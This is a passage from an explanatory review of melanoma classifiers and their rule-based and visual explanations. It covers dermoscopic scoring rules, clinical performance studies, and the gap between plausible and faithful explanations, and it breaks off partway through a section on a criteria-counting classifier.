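# Rule-based and visual explanations of skin-lesion classifiers: whether they help clinicians and what they can miss

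## How skin-lesion classifiers and their explanations work

A skin-lesion classifier is a computer program that estimates from an image whether a mole or other mark on the skin is malignant. Most of the research concerns melanoma, a cancer of the pigment-producing cells (melanocytes) that surgeons can usually cure by removing it early but that becomes far more dangerous as it grows deeper. Current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and a bare output such as 0.83 gives a dermatologist nothing to check. Researchers have therefore paired the output with explanations, which may be rules in dermatologists' own terms, lists of visual features, or coloured overlays on the image. These explanations can be judged by whether they help clinicians reach better diagnoses and by whether they describe what the classifier actually did. The answers can differ, because an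 explanation can describe the lesion correctly while misdescribing how the classifier reached its output.

### The clinical decision and dermoscopy

A dermatologist who sees a suspicious lesion can take a biopsy (often by removing the whole lesion) and send the tissue to a pathologist, monitor the lesion and look again some months later, or discharge the patient. In *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024) describe a prospective study in which dermatologists first chose no action, follow-up or excision for each lesion, then saw the output of a commercial classifier, Moleanalyzer Pro, and could change their decisions. Unnecessary excisions of benign nevi (ordinary moles) fell by 19.2%.

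Missing a melanoma does far more harm than removing a lesion needlessly. A needless excision leaves a scar and uses up a pathologist's time, while a missed melanoma keeps growing. Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues (1994) point out in *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy* that survival depends strongly on the tumour's thickness. They put the best accuracy of naked-eye examination at 60% to 80% of melanomas.

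Dermoscopy, the examination of a lesion through a lit magnifying instrument, improves on that. The dermatoscope that Nachbar and colleagues used is a hand-held tube with a lens that enlarges the skin about ten times through a glass plate. A halogen lamp lights the skin at an angle of 20 degrees, and a film of oil or disinfectant makes the outermost, horny layer more translucent. The examiner can then see structures below the surface, such as a brown mesh called the pigment network, dots and larger globules, streaks at the edge, and sometimes a blue-white haze.

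Dermatologists have named these features, and they call the ones they use in diagnosis dermoscopic criteria. Each criterion corresponds to a structure in the tissue. According to the tutorial page *7-Point Checklist*, irregular streaks correspond to merging nests of melanocytes where the outer skin meets the layer beneath, and a blue-whitish veil corresponds to sheets of heavily pigmented cells deeper down. A pathologist can therefore, in principle, confirm or refute a criterion, which is part of the reason criteria are appealing for use in explanations.

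### Two scoring rules

Experts mostly diagnose by pattern analysis, which means judging the lesion's overall appearance and takes years to learn. Scoring rules were introduced as a simpler substitute for beginners. Stolz and colleagues (1994), in *ABCD Rule of Dermatoscopy*, measured 31 features on images of 62 nevi and 95 early melanomas and found that four of them, suitably weighted, accounted for most of the ability to tell the two apart.

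| Item | What the dermatologist counts | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry (A) | Axes, out of two at right angles, across which shape, colour or structure differs | 0–2 | 1.3 |
| Border (B) | Segments, out of eight, where the pigment ends abruptly | 0–8 | 0.1 |
| Colour (C) | Colours present: white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey, black | 1–6 | 0.5 |
| Differential structure (D) | Structures present: network, homogeneous areas, dots, globules, streaks | 1–5 | 0.5 |

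The total is 1.3A + 0.1B + 0.5C + 0.5D, and it ranges from 1.0 to 8.9. A total below 4.75 points to a benign lesion, a total between 4.75 and 5.45 to a suspicious one, and a total above 5.45 to melanoma. Full asymmetry adds 2.6 points, while an abrupt edge around the whole lesion adds only 0.8. The tutorial page *ABCD Rule* shows a benign nevus with such an edge and a total of 2.8.

Nachbar and colleagues then applied the rule to 172 melanocytic lesions before excision. Of 69 melanomas, 64 scored above the upper cut-off of 5.45, and 93 of 103 nevi scored below it. The other five melanomas all scored above 4.75, one of them at 4.8. Surgeons removed all these lesions, so the results include few obviously harmless moles.

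The second rule is the 7-point checklist. In *Epiluminescence microscopy for the diagnosis of doubtful melanocytic skin lesions*, Argenziano, Fabbrocini and colleagues (1999) used 57 melanomas and 139 atypical nevi to calculate an odds ratio for each of seven criteria, which measures how much the criterion's presence raises the odds of melanoma. (Epiluminescence microscopy is an older name for dermoscopy.) Criteria with an odds ratio above 5 became major and earn 2 points; the rest are minor and earn 1. The table uses current names; Argenziano and colleagues called the veil "gray-blue areas" and irregular pigmentation "blotches".

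| Criterion | Appearance | Odds ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | Irregular meshes with thick lines | 5.19 | 2 |
| Blue-whitish veil | Irregular, confluent blue-white haze | 11.1 | 2 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | Irregular linear or dotted vessels | 7.42 | 2 |
| Irregular streaks | Uneven extensions, typically at the edge | 3.01 | 1 |
| Irregular pigmentation | Dark areas of irregular shape or placement | 4.90 | 1 |
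| Irregular dots/globules | Round structures of varied size, unevenly spread | 2.93 | 1 |
| Regression structures | White scar-like areas or blue-grey "peppering" | 3.89 | 1 |

A total of 3 or more points is classified as melanoma, so one major and one minor criterion are enough, as are three minor ones. The points reflect the strength of the evidence only roughly. Irregular pigmentation (4.90) gets half as many points as an atypical network (5.19), which gets the same number as a veil (11.1). The definitions are also stricter than the names suggest. A network counts as atypical only if it is both irregular and prominent. In the training images, a network that was merely irregular appeared in 34% of nevi and 23% of melanomas, so the phrase "irregular network" in an explanation would not be evidence of melanoma on those figures.

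Suppose a dermatologist uses the seven-point checklist to score a brown patch on the back. The pigment network has thick, dark lines and uneven meshes (2 points), and there are dots and globules of different sizes on one side (1 point). None of the other five criteria is present, so the total is 3 and the lesion is classified as melanoma. If the dermatologist instead judges the lines too fine to call the network prominent, the total drops to 1 and the lesion is classified as benign. Under the ABCD rule, the original lesion scores 4.6, just inside the benign range, for asymmetry in one axis (1.3), an abrupt edge in three segments (0.3), three colours (1.5) and three structures (1.5). Two published rules can therefore give different results for the same correctly observed features, and an explanation that cites either rule will repeat that rule's errors.

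How well the rules work also depends on who applies them. Across all 342 lesions in the study by Argenziano and colleagues, experienced observers using the checklist identified 95% of melanomas and correctly ruled out melanoma in 75% of nevi. Their results were 85% and 66% with the ABCD rule, and 91% and 90% with pattern analysis. Every ABCD total above 4.75 counted as melanoma, which partly explains why the rule did worse here than in 1994. Two less experienced observers used the checklist on a test set after a nine-hour course. They identified 93% and 85% of the melanomas, but correctly ruled out melanoma in only 45% and 48% of the nevi.

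A later revision of the checklist lowers the threshold to a single criterion. dermoscopedia's *Seven Point Checklist* reports that the revised version catches 85–93% of melanomas and clears 45–48% of benign lesions. Those ranges are identical to the two novices' results with the original threshold, so they may not come from a separate test of the revision.

### From pixels to a malignancy score

All the classifiers in the prospective studies discussed below are convolutional neural networks. Such a network receives an image of 224 by 224 pixels as about 150,000 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products. One filter might produce high values wherever dark skin meets light skin. Each later layer does the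 same with the previous layer's results, and so responds to larger and more complex patterns. The last layer multiplies these responses by weights and adds them into a single number *z*, which the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into a score between 0 and 1. For example, a *z* of 1.6 gives a score of 0.83.

Developers set the weights by training the network on thousands of images with known diagnoses. They compare each score with the diagnosis and adjust every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The network can learn to use any pattern that separates the two groups, including streaks and veils but also an ink mark or a ruler that happened to appear more often beside melanomas. A cue that predicts the label in the training images but isn't a sign of disease is called a shortcut.

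Newer systems start from a foundation model, a large general network that developers first train on images not labeled with diagnoses and then adapt to particular tasks. *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2025) introduced PanDerm, which was trained this way on over 2 million images of skin disease. Some classifiers score each of several diagnoses and predict the one with the highest score.

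To turn a single score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold, commonly 0.5. The usual measures describe the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags.
- Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it clears.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two.

Lowering the threshold for classifying a lesion as melanoma raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Accuracy is misleading when melanomas are rare. In a clinic with 20 melanomas among 1,000 lesions, a program that classified every lesion as not melanoma would have 98% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

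### Diagnostic performance in 2026

The best summary of how classifiers perform on patients in clinics is *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 11 prospective studies. Sensitivity was 80.9% for classifiers and 78.6% for dermatologists, specificity was 75.6% and 75.3%, and balanced accuracy was 78.3% and 77.4%. The differences are not significant, and the intervals are wide (63.6% to 94.5% for the classifiers' sensitivity).

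"Comparable to dermatologists" is a fair reading of those averages, but the averages are fragile. The classifier figures are plain means of ten results from only five studies. Four of the ten come from one study that tested two versions of a product in two clinics, and without them mean sensitivity drops to about 69%. In one of the studies that compared classifiers and dermatologists on the same lesions, a classifier reached a specificity of 98.3% but found only 9 of 55 melanomas. Nine of the 11 studies included only suspicious, melanocytic or pigmented lesions. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues expect this selection to raise sensitivity and lower specificity relative to routine practice.

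Only one of the 11 studies measured the sensitivity and specificity of dermatologists who could see a classifier's score, and it included just 38 melanomas. Without the score, the dermatologists caught 32 of the 38, with a specificity of 72.1%. With it, specificity rose to 83.7%. The text of the meta-analysis gives a sensitivity of 91.9% with the score, but the counts in its forest plot show that they caught all 38 melanomas, a sensitivity of 100%. The 91.9% appears to be an error, since it is the balanced accuracy that follows from those counts.

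In a second JAMA Dermatology paper, Anriot and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers a harder test, comparing an older convolutional network and two versions of PanDerm with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases. Luc Thomas, who led the work with Anriot, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to humans because they did not resemble a real consultation. His team therefore included many conditions besides melanomas and nevi, some of them very rare.

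The main measure was accuracy in choosing among nine diagnostic categories. Physicians averaged 65.9%, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, and the older network reached 56.7%. PanDerm reached 72.2% from dermoscopic images alone, compared with 59.1% for physicians with less than a year of dermoscopy experience and 74.2% for those with more than ten years. HealthDay (2026) reports 68.2% for readers with under three years of experience. This group presumably includes only those with one to three years, because its accuracy is higher than the average for all physicians.

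The ranking changed when the task was only to classify lesions as benign or malignant. PanDerm's balanced accuracy was 0.82 against the physicians' 0.65, and its specificity was 94% against 65%. PanDerm's figures imply a sensitivity of about 70%, so it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions. The experts kept the highest sensitivity, which seems more important than the headline comparison because a missed cancer is the worst error such a tool can make.

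Patient history and ordinary photographs made PanDerm worse, at 66.3%. The researchers think this was probably because the test photographs were more distant and complex than the close-ups in the training data (quoted in McNulty, 2026, *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*). The malignant lesions that both versions missed seemed to be disproportionately on acral skin, chiefly the palms and soles. Most of the readers were French and most of the patients were of European origin, so the results provide little evidence about darker skin.

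### Kinds of explanation

Explanations take four main forms. A rule-based explanation derives the output from named conditions, for instance "melanoma, because two melanoma criteria are present". A criteria list names the features without stating how they combine. A heat map marks the image regions that most influenced the output, as estimated by a method such as Grad-CAM. An example-based explanation shows images with known diagnoses that the network represents similarly to the new one. Among 26 papers on explainable skin-cancer classifiers, Allen and colleagues counted 17 with image-based explanations and 8 with text in dermatologists' terms.

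Explanations differ in how they are produced as well as in their form. Some come from a method that researchers apply after training, without changing the classifier. Heat maps are usually produced this way, and so are surrogates, which are simple models such as decision trees that researchers fit to imitate the classifier's outputs. Other explanations are part of the computation. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named criteria and then computes the diagnosis from them, so the list of criteria it displays is the input to its last step. This requires experts to annotate hundreds of images with the criteria. The first step also remains opaque. The model may predict "streaks" because of hairs in the image, and the displayed list would not show this.

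### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can describe a lesion correctly but give the wrong reason for a classifier's score. For example, a classifier might give a score of 0.86 to an image of a nevus with an irregular border and a line of surgical ink beside it, with the explanation "irregular border". A dermatologist confirms that the border is irregular and trusts the score a little more. But erasing only the ink lowers the score to 0.15, while smoothing the border and keeping the ink leaves it at 0.86, so the score depends on the ink rather than the border.

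That explanation was plausible, meaning it looked right to a clinician, but it was not faithful, because it did not describe what produced the output. Some explanations are faithful but implausible. A heat map that highlighted the ink would look absurd to a dermatologist, but it would be more useful because it would show that the classifier was using the ink as a shortcut.

Agreement with experts therefore measures only plausibility. Allen and colleagues describe a comparison of five heat-map methods in which two dermatologists identified the clinically relevant areas of melanoma images. The researchers scored each method by how much its maps overlapped with those areas, and Grad-CAM scored highest. But a faithful map would have scored badly if the classifier had relied on something outside those areas. To measure faithfulness, researchers have to compare the explanation with the classifier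 itself, for example by altering the image, as with the ink, and recording how the classifier's score changes.

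## Rules fitted to a classifier after training

Erasing a line of ink from an image and recording the classifier's new score tests one suspicion about that image. Surrogates extend this approach to hundreds or thousands of images. A surrogate is usually a decision tree, in which each path is a rule of the form "if A is above 0.3 and B is below 2, the output is nevus". A global surrogate imitates the classifier across all images, while a local one imitates it only for images similar to the one being explained. Local methods are more common, partly because deep networks are hard to imitate across all images. *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN* (Bologna and Fossati, 2020) states that simply fitting a tree to a deep network generally gives poor accuracy and fidelity.

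### ABELE, step by step

ABELE (Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars) is a local method that produces both rules and pictures. In *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2024) applied it to a 50-layer network they had trained on ISIC 2019, a public dataset of 25,331 dermoscopic images in eight diagnostic categories. On held-out images, the network detected 81.8% of melanomas with a specificity of 92.6%.

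ABELE explains the network's output for one image in six steps:

1. An encoder compresses the image from about 150,000 numbers to 256. These 256 numbers are the image's position in what researchers call a latent space.
2. A genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines candidates and keeps the best, generates other positions nearby. It looks for a mixture of neighbours that the classifier labels like the original and neighbours that it labels differently.
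3. A decoder turns each position back into a picture of a lesion, and the classifier labels the picture.
4. ABELE fits a decision tree that predicts these labels from the 256 numbers.
5. The original image's path through the tree becomes the rule. Paths that lead to another label supply the counter-rules.
6. ABELE generates new positions that satisfy the rule or a counter-rule, and decodes them. Pictures with the original's label are exemplars, and pictures with a different label are counter-exemplars.

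The encoder and decoder form an adversarial autoencoder. During training, a third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the encoder's outputs from random draws from a fixed distribution, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. As a result, positions that don't belong to any real image should still decode into believable lesions.

That was difficult with skin images because, with ordinary training, the decoder kept producing almost the same lesion. Metta and colleagues dealt with this by starting with images of 7 by 7 pixels and working up to 224 by 224, by adding noise, and by penalising batches of pictures that were too alike. The reconstruction error still ranged from 0.08 for the most common category of lesion to 0.24 for the rarest. ABELE's pictures are therefore likely to be least accurate for rare lesions, for which a clinician might need the most help.

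### What the rule contains and what the clinician sees

Metta and colleagues print the rule for one image that the network classified as a nevus:

- Rule: dimension 7 > −1.01, dimension 99 ≤ 0.07, dimension 225 > −0.75, dimension 255 ≤ −0.02, dimension 238 > 0.15 and dimension 137 ≤ −0.14 → nevus
- Counter-rule: dimension 7 ≤ −1.01 → basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads)

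The autoencoder learned these dimensions to reconstruct images, and none of them is a dermoscopic criterion. Dimension 7, for example, might reflect a mix of the lesion's colour, its size and the lighting. Metta and colleagues treat the rules as an internal format and do not show them to users.

The clinician instead sees the original image with the classifier's label, four exemplars, a counter-exemplar, and a map that marks areas counting for the label in brown and those counting against it in green. The choice of counter-exemplar depends on which neighbours the algorithm generated. For the nevus above, the neighbours' labels included nevus, basal cell carcinoma and three other categories, but not melanoma. The explanation therefore couldn't show what changes would have made the classifier label this nevus a melanoma, which is probably what a dermatologist would most want to know.

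Each pixel of ABELE's map shows the median difference between the original image and the exemplars. To test the maps, Metta and colleagues removed pixels from 200 images in order of their supposed importance and tracked the classifier's performance. The area under the resulting curve was 0.461 for ABELE and 0.736 for LIME, an older method described below. A lower figure means that the pixels removed first mattered more to the classifier. When they added pixels instead, ABELE scored 0.748 and LIME 0.417, where higher is better. These tests measure only the map's faithfulness, and Metta and colleagues report no fidelity figure for the trees that produce the rules.

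Metta and colleagues also looked for clinical meaning in the latent space as a whole. They reduced its 256 dimensions to two and trained a second classifier on the resulting plot, which separated melanomas from nevi with 78.5% accuracy. ISIC 2019 contains 12,875 nevi and 4,522 melanomas, by the count in Ilyosbekov (2025), *MelanomaNet*, so answering "nevus" every time would be 74% accurate if the plot kept those proportions. Metta and colleagues nonetheless describe their result as comparable to state-of-the-art classifiers. The gain was larger for melanoma against benign keratosis, with 85.6% accuracy compared with a baseline of 63%. Neither result shows that any single dimension corresponds to a feature a dermatologist could name.

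### The ABELE user study

Metta and colleagues tested the explanations in an online survey of 156 participants, of whom 94% had a scientific background and 27% had studied medicine or dermatology. Each of the ten questions had four parts. Participants first saw an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw another lesion with the classifier's label and rated their confidence in the label from 0 to 100. They rated their confidence again after seeing ABELE's explanation. Finally, they rated how much the exemplars and counter-exemplars had helped.

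Participants chose the right diagnosis 82.0% of the time (91.3% for those with medical training and 78.7% for those without specialist knowledge). The survey never asked anyone to diagnose a lesion without an explanation, so these results don't support the hypothesis that explanations make classification easier. Metta and colleagues count them as support, at least for experts. Guessing would give 50%, and some participants may have done better simply by choosing the pair of pictures that looked more like the lesion.

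Participants' mean confidence in the classifier's label rose from 67.7% before they saw the explanation to 77.1% afterwards, but higher confidence isn't necessarily an improvement. For the sixth question, Metta and colleagues deliberately chose a lesion that the classifier had got wrong, and showed exemplars and counter-exemplars that supported the error. Confidence started at 53.1%, the lowest of the ten questions, so participants had some sense that the label was wrong. An explanation that helped them judge the classifier would have lowered their confidence further, but this one raised it by 21.95%, the largest increase in the survey (to about 65% or 75%, depending on whether the increase is relative or in percentage points).

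Metta and colleagues suggest that people resist a first piece of bad advice but accept it when more advice agrees with it. A simpler explanation is that believable pictures raise confidence in both correct and incorrect labels. Either way, the increase in trust that they present as a success in the abstract is not evidence of better decisions.

Medical experts became more sceptical after the error. Their mean confidence was 78.0% on the first five questions, 56.2% on the sixth and 64.0% on the last four, while the average for all participants fell only from 68.8% to 66.7%. The experts may have been reacting to the bad advice, as Metta and colleagues believe. But nobody told participants which labels were wrong, and the last four lesions may have been harder to judge.

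The survey was also loosely controlled. Participants could stop early, and the analysis included anyone who had completed at least one question. This minimum is given as 10% of the questionnaire in the 2024 paper but 27% in an earlier account of the same survey, *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2021). The randomised and larger reader studies discussed later are better evidence of whether explanations change diagnoses.

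### Explanations in dermatologists' terms

A more direct way to get explanations in clinical language is to vary image features that dermatologists already assess. Stieler, Rabe and Bauer did this in *Towards Domain-Specific Explainable AI* by modifying LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Standard LIME divides an image into patches, hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the classifier's scores to estimate how much each patch matters. Instead of hiding patches, Stieler and colleagues altered border and colour, two of the four items in the ABCD rule. They left the other two, asymmetry and differential structure, for later work.

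They made a lesion's colour less suspicious by tinting the whole lesion a uniform shade, and more suspicious by adding translucent brown patches. As a control, they also rotated and shifted the images, because neither change should affect a diagnosis. For each lesion they generated 50 altered images in each direction along each dimension. The classifier was a small network trained on nevi and melanomas from HAM10000, another public dermoscopy dataset. It found 144 of the 216 melanomas in the test images.

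The paper discusses four lesions. For the two that the network classified correctly, colour had the expected effect. For example, adding patches to the nevus lowered its nevus score, and evening out the melanoma's colour lowered its melanoma score. Rotation and shifting changed the mean scores by 0.001 to 0.065. The two misclassified lesions had scores close to 0.5, and even rotation and shifting changed these erratically. Any apparent effect of colour could be part of the same instability, so the method was least informative about the errors it was meant to explain.

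The border results have a different problem. Under the ABCD rule, an abrupt edge earns points towards melanoma, as Stieler and colleagues note, but they drew a sharp line around the lesion to make it look less like melanoma and blurred the edge to make it look more like one. The score of the correctly classified melanoma changed as they predicted, so it moved in the opposite direction from the rule. For the correctly classified nevus, sharpening and blurring both lowered the nevus score, perhaps because both made the image look unnatural.

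A sentence such as "evening out the colour lowers the melanoma score" uses clinical terms and also describes the classifier, because it reports a measured response. But it doesn't establish that the classifier uses colour as the ABCD rule does. Stieler and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence linking a feature's measured importance to the lesion's actual ABCD score. They also note that someone would still have to translate the results into an explanation for users.

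MelanomaNet, which Ilyosbekov released in December 2025, appears to go further by displaying a diagnosis together with scores for the ABCDE criteria: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, diameter and evolution. These criteria are for naked-eye examination, and B and D mean different things in the dermoscopic ABCD rule. The classifier was trained on ISIC 2019 and is 85.6% accurate across eight categories, but it detects only 74.5% of melanomas.

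The ABCDE scores do not come from the classifier. A separate routine finds the lesion's outline by thresholding the image, and then takes the measurements:

| Criterion | How the routine measures it | Threshold for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Area that fails to overlap when it folds the outline along two axes | 0.3 |
| Border | Length of the outline relative to the area, and number of corners | 0.4 |
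| Colour | Number of colour clusters that each cover more than 5% of the lesion | 3 |
| Diameter | Largest extent in pixels | 114 |
| Evolution | Not measured, because it requires images from different dates | – |

Two warnings mean medium risk and three or more mean high risk. None of these scores depend on the neural network, so they don't explain the diagnosis displayed beside them, though they might be a useful second opinion on the lesion. The measurements also need careful interpretation, because a diameter in pixels depends on the magnification and cropping of the photograph.

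Another component of MelanomaNet does use the network. For each of four concepts (asymmetry, irregular border, multiple colours and large diameter), Ilyosbekov trained a linear classifier to find the direction in the network's internal features that separates images with the concept from images without it. The program then estimates whether moving in that direction would strengthen or weaken the network's prediction.

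The two sets of scores can disagree. In one of the paper's examples, the network correctly classifies a melanoma with 100% confidence. The measuring routine finds six colours and issues warnings for colour and diameter, which gives a medium risk. But the concept score for multiple colours is −0.74, so that concept counted against melanoma. A dermatologist who read only the ABCDE panel would conclude that the colours had contributed to the diagnosis. In the other example, a nevus, the routine gives the same warnings and risk, but the concept scores for both features support the diagnosis of nevus.

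Ilyosbekov uses heat maps to try to connect the classifier with the clinical criteria. The average heat inside the lesion's outline was 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and he takes this as evidence that the network focused mainly on the lesion. Showing this would require a comparison with the average outside the outline, which the paper does not give. He cautions that the explanations "cannot guarantee that the model's internal reasoning truly follows clinical logic", and he leaves a study with dermatologists to future work.

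Other systems similarly combine a network with separate measurements. *The Skincare project, an interactive deep learning system for differential diagnosis* (2020) describes a system that displays borders, asymmetries and colour areas, although its classification partly uses the extracted features. In *Interpretable AI for Dermoscopy Images of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (2024), Defresne, Coutier and colleagues wrote ABCD routines without neural networks and accurately present them as additional information for the doctor.

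Defresne and colleagues also used the same concept technique to test their network for the seven signs of the 7-point checklist, on 1,011 annotated images. All seven appeared to count towards melanoma in nearly every melanoma image. But when the researchers trained a new output layer to detect the signs from the network's features, it averaged only about 75% accuracy. They suspect the dataset was too small. Another possibility is that images with a suspicious sign are more often melanomas, so each "concept" partly measures general resemblance to melanoma. In *NeRD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn of a related problem with generated explanations, which is that choosing concepts by how well they separate the diagnoses can lead away from the criteria clinicians use.

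### Rules extracted from the network's filters

ABELE and LIME explain a classifier using only its inputs and outputs. Bologna and Fossati instead extracted rules from a classifier's layers. They tested their method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on a public set of benign and malignant skin images from the website Kaggle.

They began with the network's upper layers, which combine the filters' responses into a diagnosis. They approximated these layers with a version that first rounds each response to one of a fixed number of levels. The output can then change only when a response moves from one level to another, so the whole calculation can be written as rules such as "if filter 12 is at least 0.4 and filter 30 is below 1.1, the lesion is malignant" (the numbers are invented). Next, they treated predicting whether an image triggers each rule as a new yes-or-no task and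 applied the same rounding to the pixels. This produced a second set of rules about the brightness of pixels at particular locations.

Bologna and Fossati report high fidelity for their rules, which are global and describe the network's own parts. This makes the rules closer to the network's computation than a tree fitted to outputs alone, but no easier to interpret in dermatological terms. "Filter 12 is at least 0.4" means as little to a clinician as "dimension 7 > −1.01", and a condition on individual pixels doesn't describe a pigment network or a veil.

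A later paper from Bologna's group, *Transferring CNN Features Maps to Ensembles of Explainable Neural Networks*, passes the filters' responses to a set of smaller networks that convert exactly into rules. On a melanoma dataset, the original networks averaged 84.5% accuracy, and the top-level rules matched the model in 95.5% of cases. The method traces the rules back to squares on the image, which show the clinician where the relevant pixels are but not what is significant about them. The group has continued with this approach, and *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) presents another way of producing global rules for image networks.

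The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, a system that writes rules with exceptions in terms of filter activations. To name each filter, NeSyFOLD selects the images that activate it most strongly and checks which hand-outlined objects the active areas overlap. This works for everyday scenes because large collections of outlined objects exist. A dermoscopic version would need experts to outline networks, streaks and globules in many images. The review also notes that people quickly lose the ability to understand a rule set as it gets longer.

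### What fidelity measures

Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity. In the notation of *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023), slightly simplified, the fidelity of a surrogate *g* to a classifier *f* on *n* images is

F = (1/n) × Σ I( f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) )

where I is 1 if the two outputs match for image xᵢ and 0 if they don't. The true diagnosis does not appear in the formula. A surrogate that reproduces all of a classifier's mistakes has perfect fidelity, as it should.

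*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) claims that high fidelity ensures that an extracted tree reflects the model. An invented example shows why this is too strong. Suppose that a classifier labels a lesion as melanoma if its border is irregular, but that surgical ink beside the lesion flips the output for a regular border from benign to melanoma. A surrogate has the rule "irregular border → melanoma; otherwise benign". Researchers compare the two on 1,000 images, 40 of which contain ink:

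| Images | Number | Classifier | Surrogate | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular border, no ink | 900 | Benign | Benign | 900 |
| Irregular border, no ink | 60 | Melanoma | Melanoma | 60 |
| Regular border, ink | 40 | Melanoma | Benign | 0 |

The rule matches the classifier's output on 960 of 1,000 images, a fidelity of 96%. It disagrees on all 40 images with ink, where the classifier is using a shortcut. Anyone who used the rule to check whether the classifier was safe would conclude that it relied on borders, and the 96% fidelity would make that conclusion look well supported.

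The fidelity figure is also less impressive than it seems, because the classifier labels 900 of the 1,000 images as benign, and a surrogate that always answered "benign" would have a fidelity of 90%. The rule matches the classifier on only 60 of the 100 lesions that the classifier labels as melanoma. *DeforestVis* (2023) makes the general point that overall agreement can be a poor measure when the classes are unbalanced or when some errors are more serious than others, and both are true of melanoma. Reporting fidelity separately for each output would have revealed the 40 mismatches, but someone would still have had to look at the images to notice the ink.

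A rule with perfect fidelity can still be wrong about what the classifier responds to. Suppose that another classifier responds only to ink, and that in the test images surgeons have marked every lesion with an irregular border and no others. A rule based on irregular borders would then match the classifier on every image. The mistake would appear only in images where ink and irregular borders didn't occur together, such as those from a clinic where surgeons don't mark lesions. Cues outside the lesion can carry information. Defresne and colleagues trained a network on images with the entire lesion covered, and it still reached 35% accuracy across ten categories, compared with 17.8% for guessing in proportion to each category's frequency.

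Fitting the surrogate locally reduces some of these problems, because a simple rule has less to imitate. But *LIMEtree* (2020) identifies poor local fidelity as a major drawback of surrogate explainers. It proposes replacing the values in the tree with the classifier's own outputs, which under certain conditions guarantees that explanations taken from the tree match the classifier exactly. The result also depends on which images count as local. In tests on photographs of the retina, *ConceptSMILE* (2026) found that fidelity changed with the measure of similarity and varied more for lesions, which are small and irregular, than for other structures.

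ABELE's autoencoder also limits what the rules can reveal. The decision tree can learn about ink only if some of the synthetic neighbours have it and others don't. If the decoder tends to leave ink out of its images, or to reproduce it in all of them, the tree could match the classifier on every neighbour without revealing that the classifier relies on ink.

### The case for surrogate rules

The main practical argument for surrogates is that they don't need access to the classifier's internals. A hospital could in principle use ABELE to examine a commercial product whose maker keeps the network secret, and again after the maker replaced the network. Built-in rules wouldn't allow this, because they have to be designed into the model from the start. The hospital would still need permission to run the product on thousands of synthetic images, and an autoencoder that works well for its own patients.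 Producing a single ABELE explanation can also be slow, as Metta and colleagues acknowledged in 2021.

Counter-exemplars are also useful independently of the tree. The classifier itself labels each synthetic picture, so the labels are its real outputs even if the rule that generated the pictures is poor. A dermatologist can compare a picture labelled nevus with one labelled melanoma and notice that the second has a darker centre, or a ruler in the corner. The ruler would be a good reason to investigate. The comparison can't identify which difference changed the label, because two decoded pictures usually differ in several ways at once.

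## A classifier that diagnoses melanoma by counting criteria

A surrogate is a guess about how an existing classifier works. Researchers can avoid this guesswork by building the diagnostic rule into the classifier, as Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) did for melanomas and nevi in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Their network predicts which criteria from a fixed list are present in the image, and the diagnosis is melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma criteria.

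### The list and the count

Chanda and colleagues compiled the list from published descriptions of dermoscopic patterns and revised it after feedback from dermatologists. It contains ten criteria for melanoma, of which seven apply anywhere on the body:

- thick lines that branch or form a network
- an off-centre area without structure, in any colour except white, grey or skin colour
- grey patterns
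- vessels of several different shapes
- radial lines or pseudopods (bulb-ended projections) along only part of the edge
- black dots or globules near the edge
- white lines, or a white area without structure

The other three apply only in particular places. They are parallel lines on the skin ridges of palms and soles, pigment that spreads beyond an excision scar, and pigment that invades hair follicle openings on the face. There are also eight criteria for nevi, such as a single pattern in a single colour.

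If pₖ is the network's score for melanoma criterion k, and t is the threshold above which a criterion counts as detected, the rule is

melanoma if Σ I(pₖ > t) ≥ 2; otherwise nevus

where I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Chanda and colleagues settled on two criteria because this gave the best trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

The paper compares the classifier's rule to the 7-point checklist, which also needs at least two criteria to reach its threshold of 3 points. But two criteria aren't always enough on the checklist, because major criteria score 2 points and minor criteria score 1. Of the 21 possible pairs of its seven criteria, 15 include at least one major criterion and score 3 or 4 points. The other six contain only minor criteria and score 2. A lesion with only irregular streaks and irregular dots would therefore fall below the checklist's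 threshold, while any two melanoma criteria are enough for the classifier to diagnose melanoma.

The two lists also group features differently. The checklist counts both white scar-like areas and blue-grey peppering as regression structures and gives a single point for either or both. On the classifier's list, white areas and grey patterns are separate items, and the classifier diagnoses melanoma when both are present.

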